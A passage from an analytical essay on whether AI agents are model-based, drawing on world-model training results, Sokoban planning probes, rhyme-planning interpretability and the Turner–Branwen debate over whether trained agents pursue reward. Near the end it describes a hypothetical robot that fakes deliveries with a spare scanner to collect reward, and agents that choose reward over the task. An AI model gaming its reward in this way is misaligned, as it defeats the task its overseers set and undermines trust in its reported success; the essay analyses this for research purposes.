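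These scores measure success at tasks, and an agent can get better at tasks for reasons other than better predictions. A partial control used the same alternative actions without their consequences, training the model to prefer the expert's action to the alternative. This raised an 8-billion-parameter model's score on the shopping site from 47.3% to 53.1%, while training it to predict next states raised its score to 58.6%. However, the control training was unstable, and Zhang and colleagues report the best checkpoint before training collapsed, so the comparison is only suggestive.

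*Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents* (2026) includes a cleaner control, which trains a model to predict the next state without any signal about whether the task succeeded. The model receives a history and an action, reasons about them and writes its prediction. A second network converts the prediction and the actual next state into lists of numbers. GRPO then trains the model with a reward of 1 if the two lists are close enough and 0 otherwise.

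The researchers tested the method on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks described in text, and on $\tau^2$-Bench, where the agent handles customer-service requests. A control model received the same data and the same amount of training, but its reward depended only on whether its output was well formed.

| Training | ALFWorld | $\tau^2$-Bench |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.0% | 31.9% |
| Reward for correct format only | 15.1% | 32.2% |
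| Reward for predicting the next state | 32.6% | 38.8% |
| Reward for task success only | 81.0% | 38.0% |
| Next-state prediction, then task success | 87.9% | 43.7% |

Most of the gain from prediction training therefore depends on the prediction itself. The share of invalid tool calls, such as calls to tools that don't exist, also fell from 24.9% to 8.8% on $\tau^2$-Bench. These results are good evidence that training a network to predict consequences can change how it acts, even when nobody asks it for a prediction as it chooses an action.

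But the same experiments show that a model can get better at predicting while getting worse at choosing actions. Supervised training to reproduce the exact words of the next state left the model with an ALFWorld success rate of 2.8%, well below its score before this training. The model also lost about ten percentage points on a general-knowledge test, so the training had probably damaged other abilities. Subsequent reinforcement learning on task success raised the ALFWorld rate to 80.4%, about the same as the same reinforcement learning achieved from the original model. A low task score therefore doesn't show that a model has failed to learn the transitions.

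A prediction can also be judged correct without giving the details of the observation. The researchers used another language model as the judge, and it gave full marks to the forecast that the next observation would "describe the contents of countertop 1", although the real observation listed an apple, a knife, a potato and several other objects. On $\tau^2$-Bench, the instructions required only the structure of a structured tool reply, for example that it would contain a customer's name, but not which name. Both agents have a model of their environment under the predictive definition, but the second agent's predictions about such tools are quite abstract.

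The agent in *WMLLM* (Li, Ran and colleagues, 2026) designs molecules and predicts something narrower still, the scores each molecule will receive on several properties. It must state this forecast before submitting the molecule for evaluation, and its reward combines the molecule's actual quality with the forecast's accuracy. Li and colleagues add no separate transition model. They argue that because the forecast and the molecule come from the same internal state, better forecasting should lead to better proposals. With 3,000 evaluations, the system's ten best molecules scored 4.26 on average, against 4.18 for the strongest alternative method. The forecast explicitly predicts an action's outcome, but this does not show that a worse forecast would have led the agent to submit a different molecule.

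### Accurate predictions without a coherent model

A network can also predict well in the situations it was trained on without having learned the structure that generates them. Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025), in *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, trained a network on simulated planetary orbits until it could accurately predict the paths of planets in solar systems it had not seen. They then trained it a little further to output the force on a planet at each point of its path. A network that had learned Newton's mechanics should do this easily, since the force follows from the masses and positions, but this one did it poorly. When the researchers searched for an equation that fitted the predicted forces, they got a nonsensical law of gravity that differed for each sample of solar systems.

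Their general method, the *inductive bias probe*, tests how a network generalizes when it learns something new. In Othello, different sequences of moves can lead to the same board. The researchers label each board 0 or 1 at random, train the network on a few labelled sequences, and look at how it labels the rest. If the network represents sequences by the boards they reach, it should give the same label to sequences that reach the same board, and often different labels to sequences that reach different boards. The networks did this only weakly. They tended to group positions by which moves were legal next, which they had needed to predict the next move.

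This is a more demanding test than decoding the board from the activations. Vafa and colleagues note that an outsider may be able to decode several different descriptions of the state from the same network, and decoding alone cannot show which of them the network relies on. A language-model agent might similarly have learned which lines of output usually follow a command without keeping track of the contents of the disk that produces them. It would do well until two disks with different contents produced the same next line but different lines a few commands later.

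The result may not apply directly to language-model agents. The networks learned from a single narrow kind of sequence, while a language model learns about disks from manuals, arguments and error reports as well as terminal sessions. Planets don't respond to anybody's actions, so the orbit network never had to learn what an intervention would do. A network that fails to learn forces quickly can still have an accurate transition model for positions. Under the predictive definition, such a network has predictive information with a narrow scope.

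Prediction training provides some evidence that agents can learn knowledge that applies beyond their training tasks. In *Reinforcement World Model Learning for LLM-based Agents*, adding prediction training before training on task success raised ALFWorld scores by 4.6 points on familiar kinds of task and by 10.9 points on unfamiliar ones. If the agent had learned only rules specific to its training tasks, it should not have improved more on the unfamiliar ones. But all of these tasks take place in the same kind of simulated household, and the scores don't measure whether the agent's predictions form a consistent account of it.

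### Whether every competent agent is model-based

If general competence requires a model, as the theorem implies, then the predictive definition seems to include every agent that anyone would worry about. A term that covers all capable agents can't help to tell dangerous ones from safe ones. This objection is correct about the label alone, since calling an agent "model-based in the predictive sense" means little more than that it is good at many things.

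The definition becomes useful again if we ask what the agent predicts, how accurately and how far ahead, because agents differ widely on these points. The delivery robot that stores a value of 8 for the lift predicts a single number. A myopic agent may need no probabilities at all. An agent that meets the theorem's conditions at depth 50 may misjudge a probability of 0.7 by 0.10. At depth 200 the theorem still allows an error of 0.05, which matters for long plans. If the lift works 70% of the time, a robot that estimates 75% will put the probability of ten successful rides in a row at 5.6%, when it is actually 2.8%. Scope also matters, since a model such as MuZero's may be accurate only for the moves that the agent usually makes.

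Most arguments about risk assume that an agent can predict the results of unusual actions many steps ahead. A definition that treats predictive knowledge as a matter of degree lets us ask whether a given agent can predict that well. The disadvantage is that we have to measure the agent's predictions to find out, because we can't tell from the training algorithm or the harness code.

### The disk-space agent

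The theorem does not currently apply to the disk-space agent. The agent cannot restore a deleted log without a backup, so some states can become permanently unreachable. It sees only a few lines of terminal output, and the theorem's extension to partial observability puts no limit on how long the agent takes. Nobody has shown that the disk-space agent meets a success bound over a wide range of goals on the server. Still, the theorem makes it more plausible that training on varied, multi-step tasks will improve whatever information the network encodes about commands, because more accurate information about transitions makes more of those tasks achievable.

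Pretraining is the better reason to think the agent has predictive information. The network has very probably learned from it that compression makes text files smaller and that builds are slower without their cache. The agent is therefore model-based under the predictive definition, although it has no identifiable transition model and its reinforcement learning was model-free.

The agent probably knows much less about this particular server. The terminal output didn't show how long a build takes, so the agent must have based its prediction of an hour on typical builds, and the real build could take five minutes or a whole night. Its predictions of the server's state would presumably also be less accurate twenty commands ahead than one command ahead. A developer could measure this by restoring copies of the server, asking the agent to predict the result of each of several commands, and then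 running them. The commands should include some that the agent would never choose, because training on its own successful attempts does least to correct its predictions about those.

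## Model-based as planning by any mechanism

An agent may have accurate information about what a command would do and still choose by habit, so the planning definition counts an agent as model-based only if it forms possible courses of action and compares their predicted consequences, by any mechanism. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) made this idea precise enough to test on a network's activations. They define a plan as a sequence of possible future actions, and say that an agent plans if it forms plans, it evaluates them by predicting their consequences, and they influence what it does.

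### Planning without an explicit model

Researchers in reinforcement learning usually reserve the term "decision-time planning" for agents that query an explicit model, as MuZero does in its tree search. Bush and colleagues keep the rest of that definition but drop the requirement for an explicit model. The agent must still predict consequences, but any part of it can do so. They point out that other fields already define planning this way. Classical AI defines it as a search for a sequence of actions that leads to a goal, and one definition from neuroscience is choosing actions based on how desirable their outcomes are.

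MuZero with tree search meets all three conditions, but Dyna-Q doesn't, because it uses its model only to update its table. Bush and colleagues deliberately exclude this kind of background planning. The robot that reads its turns from an engineer's card doesn't meet the conditions either, because it never forms a plan.

The delivery robot with stored values of 8 and 6 is a closer case, because a value is a predicted consequence and the robot compares two of them. But it never puts actions together into a sequence. In the lobby, it only looks up two numbers it learned earlier. If a plan didn't have to be a sequence, every Q-learning agent would count as a planner.

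Bush and colleagues still call their agent model-free, because it has no explicit model of its environment and its training algorithm does not use one. Under the planning definition, the same agent is model-based. The labels are compatible because "model-free" describes the agent's design and training, while the planning definition describes what the network computes when it acts.

### A Sokoban agent that learned to plan

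In the puzzle game Sokoban, an agent pushes four boxes onto four targets on an eight-by-eight board, where some squares are walls. It can't pull, so a box in a corner stays there, and one careless push can make the level unsolvable. The agent loses 0.01 points for each step and gains 1 point for each box pushed onto a target and 10 for completing the level.

The agent, a 2019 design called DRC, is a recurrent network with three layers. It runs through all three layers three times before each move, and each pass is called a *tick*. Its activations have the same eight-by-eight layout as the board, with 32 numbers for each square in each layer. Bush and colleagues trained it for 250 million transitions with an actor-critic algorithm, which adjusts a policy using a learned value function and no transition model. The trained agent solved 97.3% of unseen levels.

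To test whether the agent forms plans, the researchers trained *linear probes*, which are simple classifiers that read one fact from a network's activations. For each square, one probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto it, if at all. Another predicted the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. The researchers scored the probes by F1, which accounts for both false alarms and missed cases and equals 1 for a perfect classifier. For pushes to the left, probes that read a three-by-three patch of activations scored 0.92 to 0.93. Similar probes that read the board itself scored only 0.41, so the network had already done most of the computation needed to predict the pushes.

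When drawn as arrows on the board, the decoded directions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets. These plans show where each box should go, but not when it should move. Probes for the action due in two or more steps did only slightly better than probes on the raw board.

The plans also changed before the agent moved. In some levels, the arrows first traced an obvious route that a wall made impossible, and then a longer route that worked. In others, the agent changed which box it planned to push to which target. The arrows grew forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, often along several routes at once.

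Bush and colleagues then forced the agent to stand still for the first five steps, which gave it 15 extra ticks of computation. During this time, the decoded plans became steadily better predictions of the agent's later behavior. In one set of 200 levels, the agent starts next to a box at the mouth of a corridor, with a target beside the box. Pushing the box onto the target earns an immediate reward but seals the corridor, which contains another box. The agent solved none of these levels without the extra time and the vast majority with it. It began to benefit from extra computation at the same stage of training when its plans became decodable.

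To test whether the plans influence behaviour, the researchers wrote different plans into the network. They designed levels with a short and a long route to the same result, where the agent normally takes the short one. They then added the probe's vector for "never" to the activations for squares on the short route, and the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. An intervention counted as successful if the agent solved the level by the long route. The route was the agent's own path in half the levels and a box's path in the other half. For comparison, they repeated the experiment with vectors from randomly initialised probes.

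| Layer changed | Agent's route: trained probe | Agent's route: random probe | Box's route: trained probe | Box's route: random probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

The random vectors sometimes worked too, so the evidence is stronger for some layers than for others. The 200 levels of each type also provide fewer than 200 independent tests, because they are rotations and reflections of 25 designs. Even so, a success rate of 98.8% is hard to explain if the arrows don't affect the agent's movements. Writing the right arrows into the network also let it solve corridor levels that it otherwise failed when given no extra time.

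### How the network builds a plan

The examples of revised plans are suggestive, but Bush and colleagues selected them by eye, and the examples don't show how the network evaluates a route. In *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) looked for the mechanism in the weights of a similar network, which played on 10×10 boards.

They found that probes were unnecessary. The network has 96 channels, each holding one number per square. In 59 of them, which they call *path channels*, a high value on a square directly means that a box or the agent will move in a certain direction from there. Erasing what the path channels had stored from earlier ticks lowered the share of solved levels by 57.6%, while erasing the other 37 channels lowered it by 10.5%. Erasing an equal number of path channels, chosen at random, lowered it by 41.3%.

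The weights between these channels extend the plan. In a simplified case, a box is on square 1 of a corridor and its target is on square 5, so the box has to move right from squares 1, 2, 3 and 4. The network first marks "right" on square 1 and on square 4, beside the target. One set of weights copies a mark one square forwards, from 1 to 2, and another copies it one square backwards, from 4 to 3. This completes the route in one round of copying, whereas a search that only went forwards would have needed three.

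If a wall is added on square 3, the network places a negative value where the route hits the wall, and the backward-copying weights carry that value back towards the box. This weakens the mark for "right" on the box's square, so a different direction can replace it. Where two routes remain, the channels for different directions suppress each other on the same square, and the stronger one stays active. When Taufeeque and colleagues removed the weights responsible for this suppression in a level with two equally good routes, both routes stayed active.

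This is a limited kind of evaluation. The network's weights encode where a box ends up after a push, so it predicts whether a route is possible, and it drops routes that fail. But it doesn't appear to add up the penalty for each step. It tends to take the shorter route because marks from the two ends meet sooner there, and the researchers could exploit this to make it take the longer one. MuZero, in contrast, estimates the return from each position it searches.

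| Evidence | Condition it mainly supports |
|---|---|
| Probes and path channels predict later moves and pushes | Forms plans |
| Negative values at obstacles remove impossible routes | Evaluates plans by predicted consequences |
| Plans improve with extra ticks | Forms and evaluates plans |
| Writing in a different route changes the agent's route | Plans influence action |

Taufeeque and colleagues describe the copying weights as part of a learned transition model. This makes it less obvious that the agent is model-free even under the explicit-model definition, since an engineer can now point to the weights that predict where a push leads. But if "identifiable" means "identifiable with current methods", an agent could become model-based when researchers discover such weights, without any change to its network. A more sensible requirement is a component that can be queried about any state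 and action. The copying weights don't meet that standard, because they extend routes one square at a time and never return a complete next position.

Sokoban is also unusually well suited to this architecture. A push changes only neighbouring squares, and the network applies the same small set of weights to every square. A server's file system is much less regular. Bush and colleagues found preliminary evidence of planning in a more ordinary feedforward network playing Sokoban and in a DRC agent playing a version of Pac-Man, but they leave open whether a generic agent can learn to plan in a generic environment. The Sokoban results show that model-free training can produce a planner, but they don't establish how often it does.

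### Rhymes that a language model chooses early

A language model writes one token at a time, but it may prepare later tokens in its activations. Rhyme is a convenient test, because a poet who wants the second line of a couplet to rhyme and make sense has to think of its last word before writing the rest of the line.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic studied this in the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku by looking for *features*, patterns of activation that correspond to a recognisable concept. When the first line of a poem ended in "grab it", features for "rabbit" became active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. These features also contributed to earlier words in the second line, such as the "like" in a comparison that ended with "rabbit". When the researchers suppressed the features, the model ended the line with "habit" and changed the wording before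 it. They also injected features for an unrelated word into 25 poems, and the line ended with that word in 70% of cases.

Later tests separate two parts of this result. *What's the plan?* (2026) defines *forward planning* as encoding something about a later word at an early position in the text, and *backward planning* as preparing for that word in the words between. It reports evidence of implicit planning in 23 open models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026) found only forward planning in the Qwen-3 family. The study weakened the features for the first line's rhyme and strengthened those for a different one, which changed the second line's rhyme in the models with 8 to 14 billion parameters. When the models were then given the altered middle of the line without continuing the intervention, they returned to the original rhyme in nearly 60% of cases,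 so the middle had apparently not been shaped much to fit the new ending.

A model can also encode a rhyme at the line break without using it. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) therefore distinguishes positions where a probe can read the coming rhyme from positions where swapping in activations from another poem changes the rhyme. Only the second kind of result is evidence for the third condition. *Planning or Improvisation?* (2026) applied interventions at the line break in small open models and found no effect on the rhyme in 8,640 generated lines, although the same interventions changed the rhyme when applied as the model wrote the last word. The models seemed to choose the rhyme only when they reached it. One explanation is scale, since the tested models were at least a hundred times smaller than the paper's estimate of Claude 3.5 Haiku's size. But scale doesn't easily account for reports of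 planning in models with only a billion parameters, and the results may differ because the studies define success differently. Even the Anthropic researchers found features for a planned word in only about half of their poems.

Rhyme may also be a special case. *What Is the Minimum Architecture for Prolepsis?* (2026) suggests that rhymes have clear features because poems and nursery rhymes are common in training text. The same method found no comparable features for code or cooking. However, the method can only find plans that use such features, so models may still plan in those areas.

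These studies support the first condition and, in some models, the third, but they provide much less evidence for the second. Although a model that settles on "rabbit" has chosen the line's last word in advance, nobody has shown that it compared how the line would turn out with "rabbit" and with "habit". Any consequences it predicted would also only be more text. If the disk-space agent had settled on the word "compress" before writing the rest of its command, it would have been planning tokens in the same limited sense, without necessarily predicting anything about the disk.

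### Search written out as text

A language model can also plan in its reasoning text. *Kimi k1.5* (2025), a technical report on a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, explains how this resembles search. A conventional search program builds a tree of partial solutions, scores them, and extends the promising ones. If the history of such a search fits into the model's context, the model can write it out as one sequence. Writing a next step extends a branch, a remark that the step won't work serves as a low score, and "go back to the previous idea" is backtracking. A longer context has roughly the same effect as more search steps. The developers didn't use tree search, a value function, or a separate model that scores intermediate steps.

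Policy-gradient training can produce this behaviour from the final reward alone. Suppose each idea that a model proposes for a problem is right 30% of the time. A model that submits its first idea succeeds in 30% of attempts. Now let it check each idea, predict whether it will fail, and try another if so, up to three ideas in all. Say the check catches 80% of wrong ideas and never rejects a right one. If $S_k$ is the chance of success with $k$ ideas left, then

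$$S_1 = 0.3, \qquad S_k = 0.3 + 0.7 \times 0.8 \times S_{k-1},$$

which gives $S_2 \approx 0.47$ and $S_3 \approx 0.56$. In a group of attempts at the same problem, those that propose, check and retry will succeed more often than the others. GRPO reinforces the whole of a successful attempt, including the tokens that rejected a wrong idea, so the habit of checking becomes more common.

The gain from retrying depends on how well the model checks its ideas. If it rejects right and wrong ideas equally often, its chance of success stays at 30% however many times it retries, so training does not favour retrying. The algorithm therefore rewards predictions indirectly when they improve the final choice, even though it contains no term for accurate prediction. It does not directly improve the accuracy of predictions that the model writes down and then ignores.

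In mathematics, the model can check an idea by writing more mathematics, but to check an idea in text on a server, an agent has to predict what the server would do. It is often easier to run a harmless command and look at the output. Training on task success reinforces whichever works better, so an agent that usually gets quick and safe feedback may learn little forecasting.

### Whether reasoning text drives the action

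A remark that sounds like an evaluation could be a plausible reason that the network produced after it had already selected an action. Researchers test this by changing the text and observing whether the action changes.

Okcu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, ran such tests with gpt-oss-20b, an open model from OpenAI. The agent moves through a grid world, where it fetches a key, unlocks a door and reaches a goal. Transitions are deterministic, and the model receives the whole grid at each step. The researchers could interrupt the reasoning at any point, force an immediate choice, and read the probability the model assigned to each of the four moves.

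One experiment combined the prompt from one decision with the beginning of the model's reasoning from another, which had led to a different move. The model gave the move that matched the transplanted reasoning a probability of 0.60 to 0.67, and the move it had originally made for that prompt only 0.13 to 0.17, whether the first 10%, 50% or 90% of the reasoning was transplanted. Another experiment added one sentence saying that the model's second choice was correct. The model always switched to the suggested move when it had given its eventual move a probability below 0.7, and switched in 62.5% of cases when that probability was at least 0.95. A neutral sentence changed the preferred move in only 9.6% of cases overall.

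The reasoning text therefore has a large effect on the choice of move, but the preferred move typically stopped changing about halfway through the text. In 753 decisions, the text explicitly committed to a move, and in all but one of these the preference had settled before that statement, usually hundreds of tokens earlier. So a sentence late in the reasoning may report a preference that earlier sentences helped to form.

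Correct information about the grid didn't always determine the move either. In three examined cases, the model correctly answered a separate question about whether a direction was blocked and still chose to walk into the wall. Only 14 of the 682 changes in its preferred move coincided with a change in whether its reports about the current state were correct. The model may fail to use such facts when choosing a move, even though it can state them when asked.

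Okcu and colleagues also tried to change the move by editing the activations, as Bush and colleagues had done in Sokoban. Adding a vector associated with a particular move produced that move in 3.6% of cases, the same rate as a random vector. Replacing all the activations for the last few reasoning tokens with those from another decision worked in 20.8% of cases at best. Okcu and colleagues caution that other edits might work better. For now, it is much easier to intervene in this agent through its text.

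How much an agent depends on its reasoning text varies with its training. *Agentic Critical Training* (2026) trains an agent to judge between alternative actions. The paper tested the agent on 400 pairs of actions from ALFWorld's household tasks, inserting a plausible but wrong argument for the worse action. The original model followed the wrong argument in 81.75% of cases, and the trained model in 28.25%. The trained model still used its own reasoning to some extent, since its accuracy fell from 86.5% to 80.75% when it had to choose without reasoning.

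Some resistance to edited reasoning is compatible with planning and may even be a sign of it, because a planner with accurate knowledge of its environment ought to reject a forecast that contradicts that knowledge. An agent that accepts any argument isn't evaluating anything. A simple reading of the third condition doesn't account for this, and it makes the original model the better planner because the text almost completely controls that model's choice.

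Other experiments show that tests can easily overstate the effect. *Why2Speak* (2026) studies models that decide whether to intervene or stay silent. Cutting their reasoning short changed many decisions, partly because it disrupted the usual format. The paper compared the shortened reasoning with meaningless filler and found that the content had a real but modest influence. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) changed a single step of the reasoning, removed everything after it and made the model continue. It found that even when an observer can predict the answer from the reasoning, the reasoning doesn't reliably control the answer.

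*Where Do Embodied Decisions Come From?* (2026) reversed the direction stated in an embodied agent's reasoning, changing left to right, and left the scene description unchanged. The agent's decisions got worse. This was meant to rule out simple copying of direction words, but an agent that copied the word "right" would go wrong in the same way. A more informative edit would keep the recommended direction and change only the forecast behind it.

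### When reasoning text predicts the result of a command

When the disk-space agent wrote that deleting the cache would make the next build take an hour, did it consult a transition model?

There is a good case for saying yes. In that sentence, the agent starts from the server's current state and predicts what would follow from an action, which is what a transition model does. If the agent then avoids the action because of the predicted hour, the prediction has served the same purpose as the separate simulation call in a harness like WebDreamer's. The network could write the same words in both cases, and the only difference would be whether a programmer arranged for the prediction or the agent produced it unprompted.

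One objection to calling the disk-space agent model-based is that it has no separable model. The same weights produced both the forecast and the command, and there is no forecasting component to which an engineer could submit a list of actions. The agent is therefore still model-free under the explicit-model definition. The objection doesn't apply to the planning definition, which allows any mechanism, and the Sokoban network shows that the same set of weights can be used for both prediction and choice.

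A second argument is that the evaluation isn't systematic. The agent predicted one drawback of one option and said nothing about what could go wrong with the other, such as losing access to a log that a running process still needs. *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan* (2026) similarly argues that language-model agents that reason step by step score each action only by how good it looks locally. It proposes a search that simulates where each action leads and compares whole courses of action. This is a fair criticism of how well such agents plan, but the definition doesn't set a minimum for thoroughness. MuZero's search also ignores most actions to which its policy assigns low probability. An agent that compares two options on the basis of one prediction is therefore still planning, even if it plans poorly.

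The most important argument is the third, that the sentence may be a rationalisation. Pretraining text describes many administrators who compress old logs and few who delete a cache without asking, so the agent may have preferred the logs from the moment it saw the list of directories. In that case, the sentence about the build explains a choice the agent would have made anyway. The results of Okcu and colleagues make this a realistic possibility, since preferences in their grid world usually settled long before they appeared in the text.

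I think reasoning text counts as consulting a transition model if its prediction depends on the state and action, and a different prediction could change the agent's choice. A developer can test both conditions rather than judge how sincere the transcript sounds.

To test the second requirement, the developer restores the server to its state before the choice and keeps the reasoning text up to the forecast. In one set of runs, the text continues with the original forecast of an hour, and in another with "a few seconds". The agent then continues freely. If it deletes the cache in 5% of the first set and 60% of the second, the forecast clearly affects the choice. The developer should also change an irrelevant detail of similar length, to measure how much any edit disturbs the agent. It helps that the developer can predict the specific effect of changing the forecast. A general drop in performance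 could come from confusion, so *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* (2026) uses interventions with a known target answer.

An agent could pass this test with a worthless forecast. If it writes "an hour" about every cache on every server, the phrase may influence its choice without reflecting anything about builds. So the developer should also change the facts. If a server's terminal history shows a complete build finishing in ten seconds, an agent that makes real predictions should no longer expect an hour. If it then deletes the cache, the new facts have changed both its forecast and its command. Changing the facts also avoids the problem of an agent resisting an edited forecast because it has good evidence against it.

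If the disk-space agent passes both tests, it meets all three conditions for this decision. It formed two courses of action, predicted a consequence of at least one, and chose accordingly. If it fails the second test, it didn't make the choice in its reasoning text, but it might still have planned. The network could have compared the options in its activations before it wrote the sentence, much as the Sokoban network compares routes before it moves. To show that, researchers would need probes and interventions like those Bush and colleagues used, but they wouldn't have a 64-square board to guide their search.

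An agent like this may also plan some commands and issue others from habit, even within a single task. The agent's first command listed the largest directories, which is how almost anyone would start, so a learned habit is enough to explain it. The choice between the cache and the logs was less routine, so a forecast could influence it more.

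## Arguments that a trained agent will pursue reward

A planner needs some standard for choosing among predicted outcomes. Developers train the disk-space agent to earn reward, so one might expect it to judge outcomes by reward. A capable agent would then take the reward without doing the task whenever it could. Alex Turner, an alignment researcher, argued against this expectation in 2022, and the dispute that followed was partly about whether language models are model-free.

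### Reward as reinforcement

Turner's essay, *Reward is not the optimization target*, calls an agent a *reward optimizer* if it reliably chooses reward over completing the task when it can't have both. The disk-space agent would qualify if it would rather make the automatic check record a 1 while the disk is full than free the space and have a broken check record a 0. The definition concerns only choices, so an agent could satisfy it without representing reward or searching for ways to get it.

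In policy-gradient training, reward scales the update to the weights, and the policy need not receive it as an input. When an attempt at the disk task earns an advantage of $+1$, the update strengthens the computations that produced the attempt's tokens, which were probably about large directories and old logs. Turner argues that training strengthens a thought about reward only if the network already has that thought and it helps to produce the action. He asks why anyone would expect such thoughts in particular. An agent that learns to pick up rubbish in a blue room also sees blue walls every time it is rewarded, but nobody expects it to clean in order to see them.

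One reply is that training selects for agents that get a lot of reward, and an agent that cares about reward should get the most. Turner answers that training selects just as strongly for anything that always accompanies reward. Suppose an agent gets reward exactly when it reaches a goal, and the goal is the only red object. An agent that wants reward, one that wants to reach the goal and one that likes red objects would all get the same reward, so selection cannot favour the one that wants reward. He adds that evolution selected humans for reproductive fitness, but humans do not mainly pursue it.

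Turner also argues that an agent with foresight would have a reason to avoid its own reward button. If it already cares about clean rooms, it can predict that pressing the button would train it to press the button again, and that it would then clean fewer rooms. To reason this way, the agent must predict the consequences of an unusual action and reject the action because of them. Part of his case therefore depends on the trained agent being a planner, even though people often cite the essay as a claim about agents that don't plan.

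Turner accepts that some algorithms do make reward the target, and gives value iteration and AIXI as examples. Value iteration computes values by repeatedly sweeping through all the states of a known problem. A very large reward anywhere raises the value of every state from which the agent can reach it, so the resulting policy heads for that reward however far away the agent starts. AIXI is a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment and chooses the actions with the highest expected reward. Turner doubts that we can learn much about real training from either, because a real agent never explores everything and does not learn to seek rewards it has never received, just as a person who never tries a drug does not learn to crave it.

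Two reservations in the essay apply directly to language-model agents. Turner noted that training on a broad mix of tasks might favour thoughts about reward, because these are useful in every task, whereas knowledge about disks is useful in only some. He also wrote that starting from a pretrained language model would change which computations are available for reinforcement, in a way he had not yet tried to analyse. In September 2023 he added a note that the essay addresses the model-free policy-gradient setting, including PPO and REINFORCE. He has since said that the note describes the setting he analysed, and that the lesson applies more generally.

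### A planner produced by model-free training

The essayist Gwern Branwen has repeatedly pressed an objection that applies to the note. A participant in the LessWrong discussion *When is reward ever the optimization target* cited his view that reward is the target for a broad range of algorithms, and asked for theorems or experiments that would establish which ones. Branwen answered that one can't infer anything about the agent from how its training algorithm is classified. A policy-gradient algorithm has no representation of the environment, but it can produce a network that has one, and that network can use its knowledge to get reward. His main example is the bandit network that changes arms after the payouts swap, even though its weights are frozen.

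Branwen's comparison with evolution makes the same point. Evolution does not plan, yet it produced people who can plan how to win a game of Go. So even if an algorithm does not use a model to maximize reward, something it produces might. Conversely, a model-based algorithm can produce a set of habits that takes little compute to run, much as MuZero's policy keeps most of its strength without search.

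The Sokoban agent supports this objection better than the bandit network does. There is direct evidence that the Sokoban agent plans, whereas a fixed response to an estimated state is enough to explain the bandit network's choices. But neither example shows that the trained network is a reward optimizer in Turner's sense, because neither network had to choose between getting reward and doing the task.

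Suppose we illustrate such a choice by adding a screen to the bandit. The screen shows the network each payout while the trainer's computer keeps its own record, and the two always agree during training. After training, the left arm's payouts appear only on the screen, and the right arm's only in the computer's record. The network will choose the left arm, because the screen is its only evidence. It has learned to pursue something that always accompanied the trainer's number during training, which is roughly what Turner predicted. One could also say that the number on the screen was the reward all along. Branwen's objection succeeds against the inference from algorithm to agent, but it doesn't settle which of the quantities that agreed in training the agent now pursues.

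### When people disagree about whether language models are model-based

In the same discussion, Seth Herd, whose cognitive neuroscience research was largely about dopamine, argued that smart reinforcement-learning agents will optimize reward. He supposed that language models were model-free but expected developers to turn them into agents with explicit goals. Another participant strongly disagreed that they were model-free, saying that language models are model-based with the usual data and training, even before any training on feedback. When someone asked what "model-based" meant, one person replied that the definition becomes unclear outside classic reinforcement learning, so it would be better to discuss which properties lead to which behaviour.

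Both claims about language models can be true. For the disk-space agent, Herd's remark is correct under the explicit-model definition, and the opposite claim is correct under the predictive definition because pretraining teaches the network about commands. Whether the agent plans is a separate question.

Branwen's more specific reason for calling language models model-based is that pretraining teaches them to imitate people, and people plan. This makes it more plausible that the network has learned some planning, but it gives much less support to the claim that the network pursues reward. The administrators whose terminal sessions the network imitates were trying to keep servers running, and the reward from the later training stage did not exist yet. A network that copied their planning faithfully would presumably copy their aim too.

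### What a planner maximizes

A planner could score its predictions by the true reward signal, the number that the training process will record. It could use a learned estimate of value, which is the agent's estimate, based on experience, of how much reward will follow. Or it could use a goal represented in the policy, such as an empty disk or a delivered parcel, without reference to reward. In ordinary situations all three lead to the same choices, which is why people rarely distinguish them.

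Suppose the delivery robot's points come from a scanner that reads the parcel's label, and a spare scanner in the lobby is connected to the same computer. The robot could peel off the label, hold it to the spare scanner and receive 10 points without delivering anything. Taking the lift brings 8 points on average. The robot has a perfect transition model, so it correctly predicts the result of both actions, but it has never tried the label trick, and its learned value for a parcel left in the lobby is 1.

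| What the planner maximizes | Value of taking the lift | Value of the label trick | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward signal | 8 | 10 | Label trick |
| Learned estimate of value | 8 | 1 | Lift |
| Probability that the parcel arrives | 0.8 | 0 | Lift |

All of these robots are model-based under every definition, but only one of them cheats. The robot with the learned estimate may start cheating too. If it tries the trick once while exploring and continues to learn, the estimate will rise towards 10. The robot whose goal is for the parcel to arrive has no such tendency unless further training changes that goal.

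It can be hard to tell from human choices whether people pursue reward. Herd points out that people are model-based for important decisions, but most say they would refuse to enter Robert Nozick's experience machine, a hypothetical device that would give them a life of maximally rewarding simulated experiences. Their refusal looks like evidence that planners need not pursue reward, but Herd thinks people do pursue it, only badly. In Herd's explanation, people vividly imagine the suffering of the family they would leave behind, which lowers their estimate of the whole option. That explanation is compatible with people maximizing a learned estimate, but it makes the claim that they pursue reward difficult to test, since almost any refusal could reflect such an estimate. People may also refuse simply because they care about their families.

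### AlphaZero and the limits of search

Turner and Branwen disagree about whether even AlphaZero optimizes reward. It seems to be the clearest case of a trained system that maximizes reward, because it has an explicit model, searches it at every move and receives a reward for winning. Turner says that a system optimizes reward if most of its optimization comes from explicit search on the reward itself, as in AIXI, but that AlphaZero as a whole does not qualify. Branwen, writing as gwern in *All of gwern's Comments + Replies*, answers that it does, because Monte Carlo tree search is asymptotically optimal.

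Their disagreement depends on how far the search goes. AlphaZero's search uses the true result only for positions in which the game has ended, and a learned value function everywhere else. Chess has about 30 legal moves in each position, which gives about 590 trillion sequences of ten moves. Suppose the value function rates the position after move A at $+0.4$ and the position after move B at $+0.1$, although A loses by force forty moves later. A search ten moves deep will choose A. With unlimited time, the search would reach the end of every line, replace the estimates with true results, and choose B.

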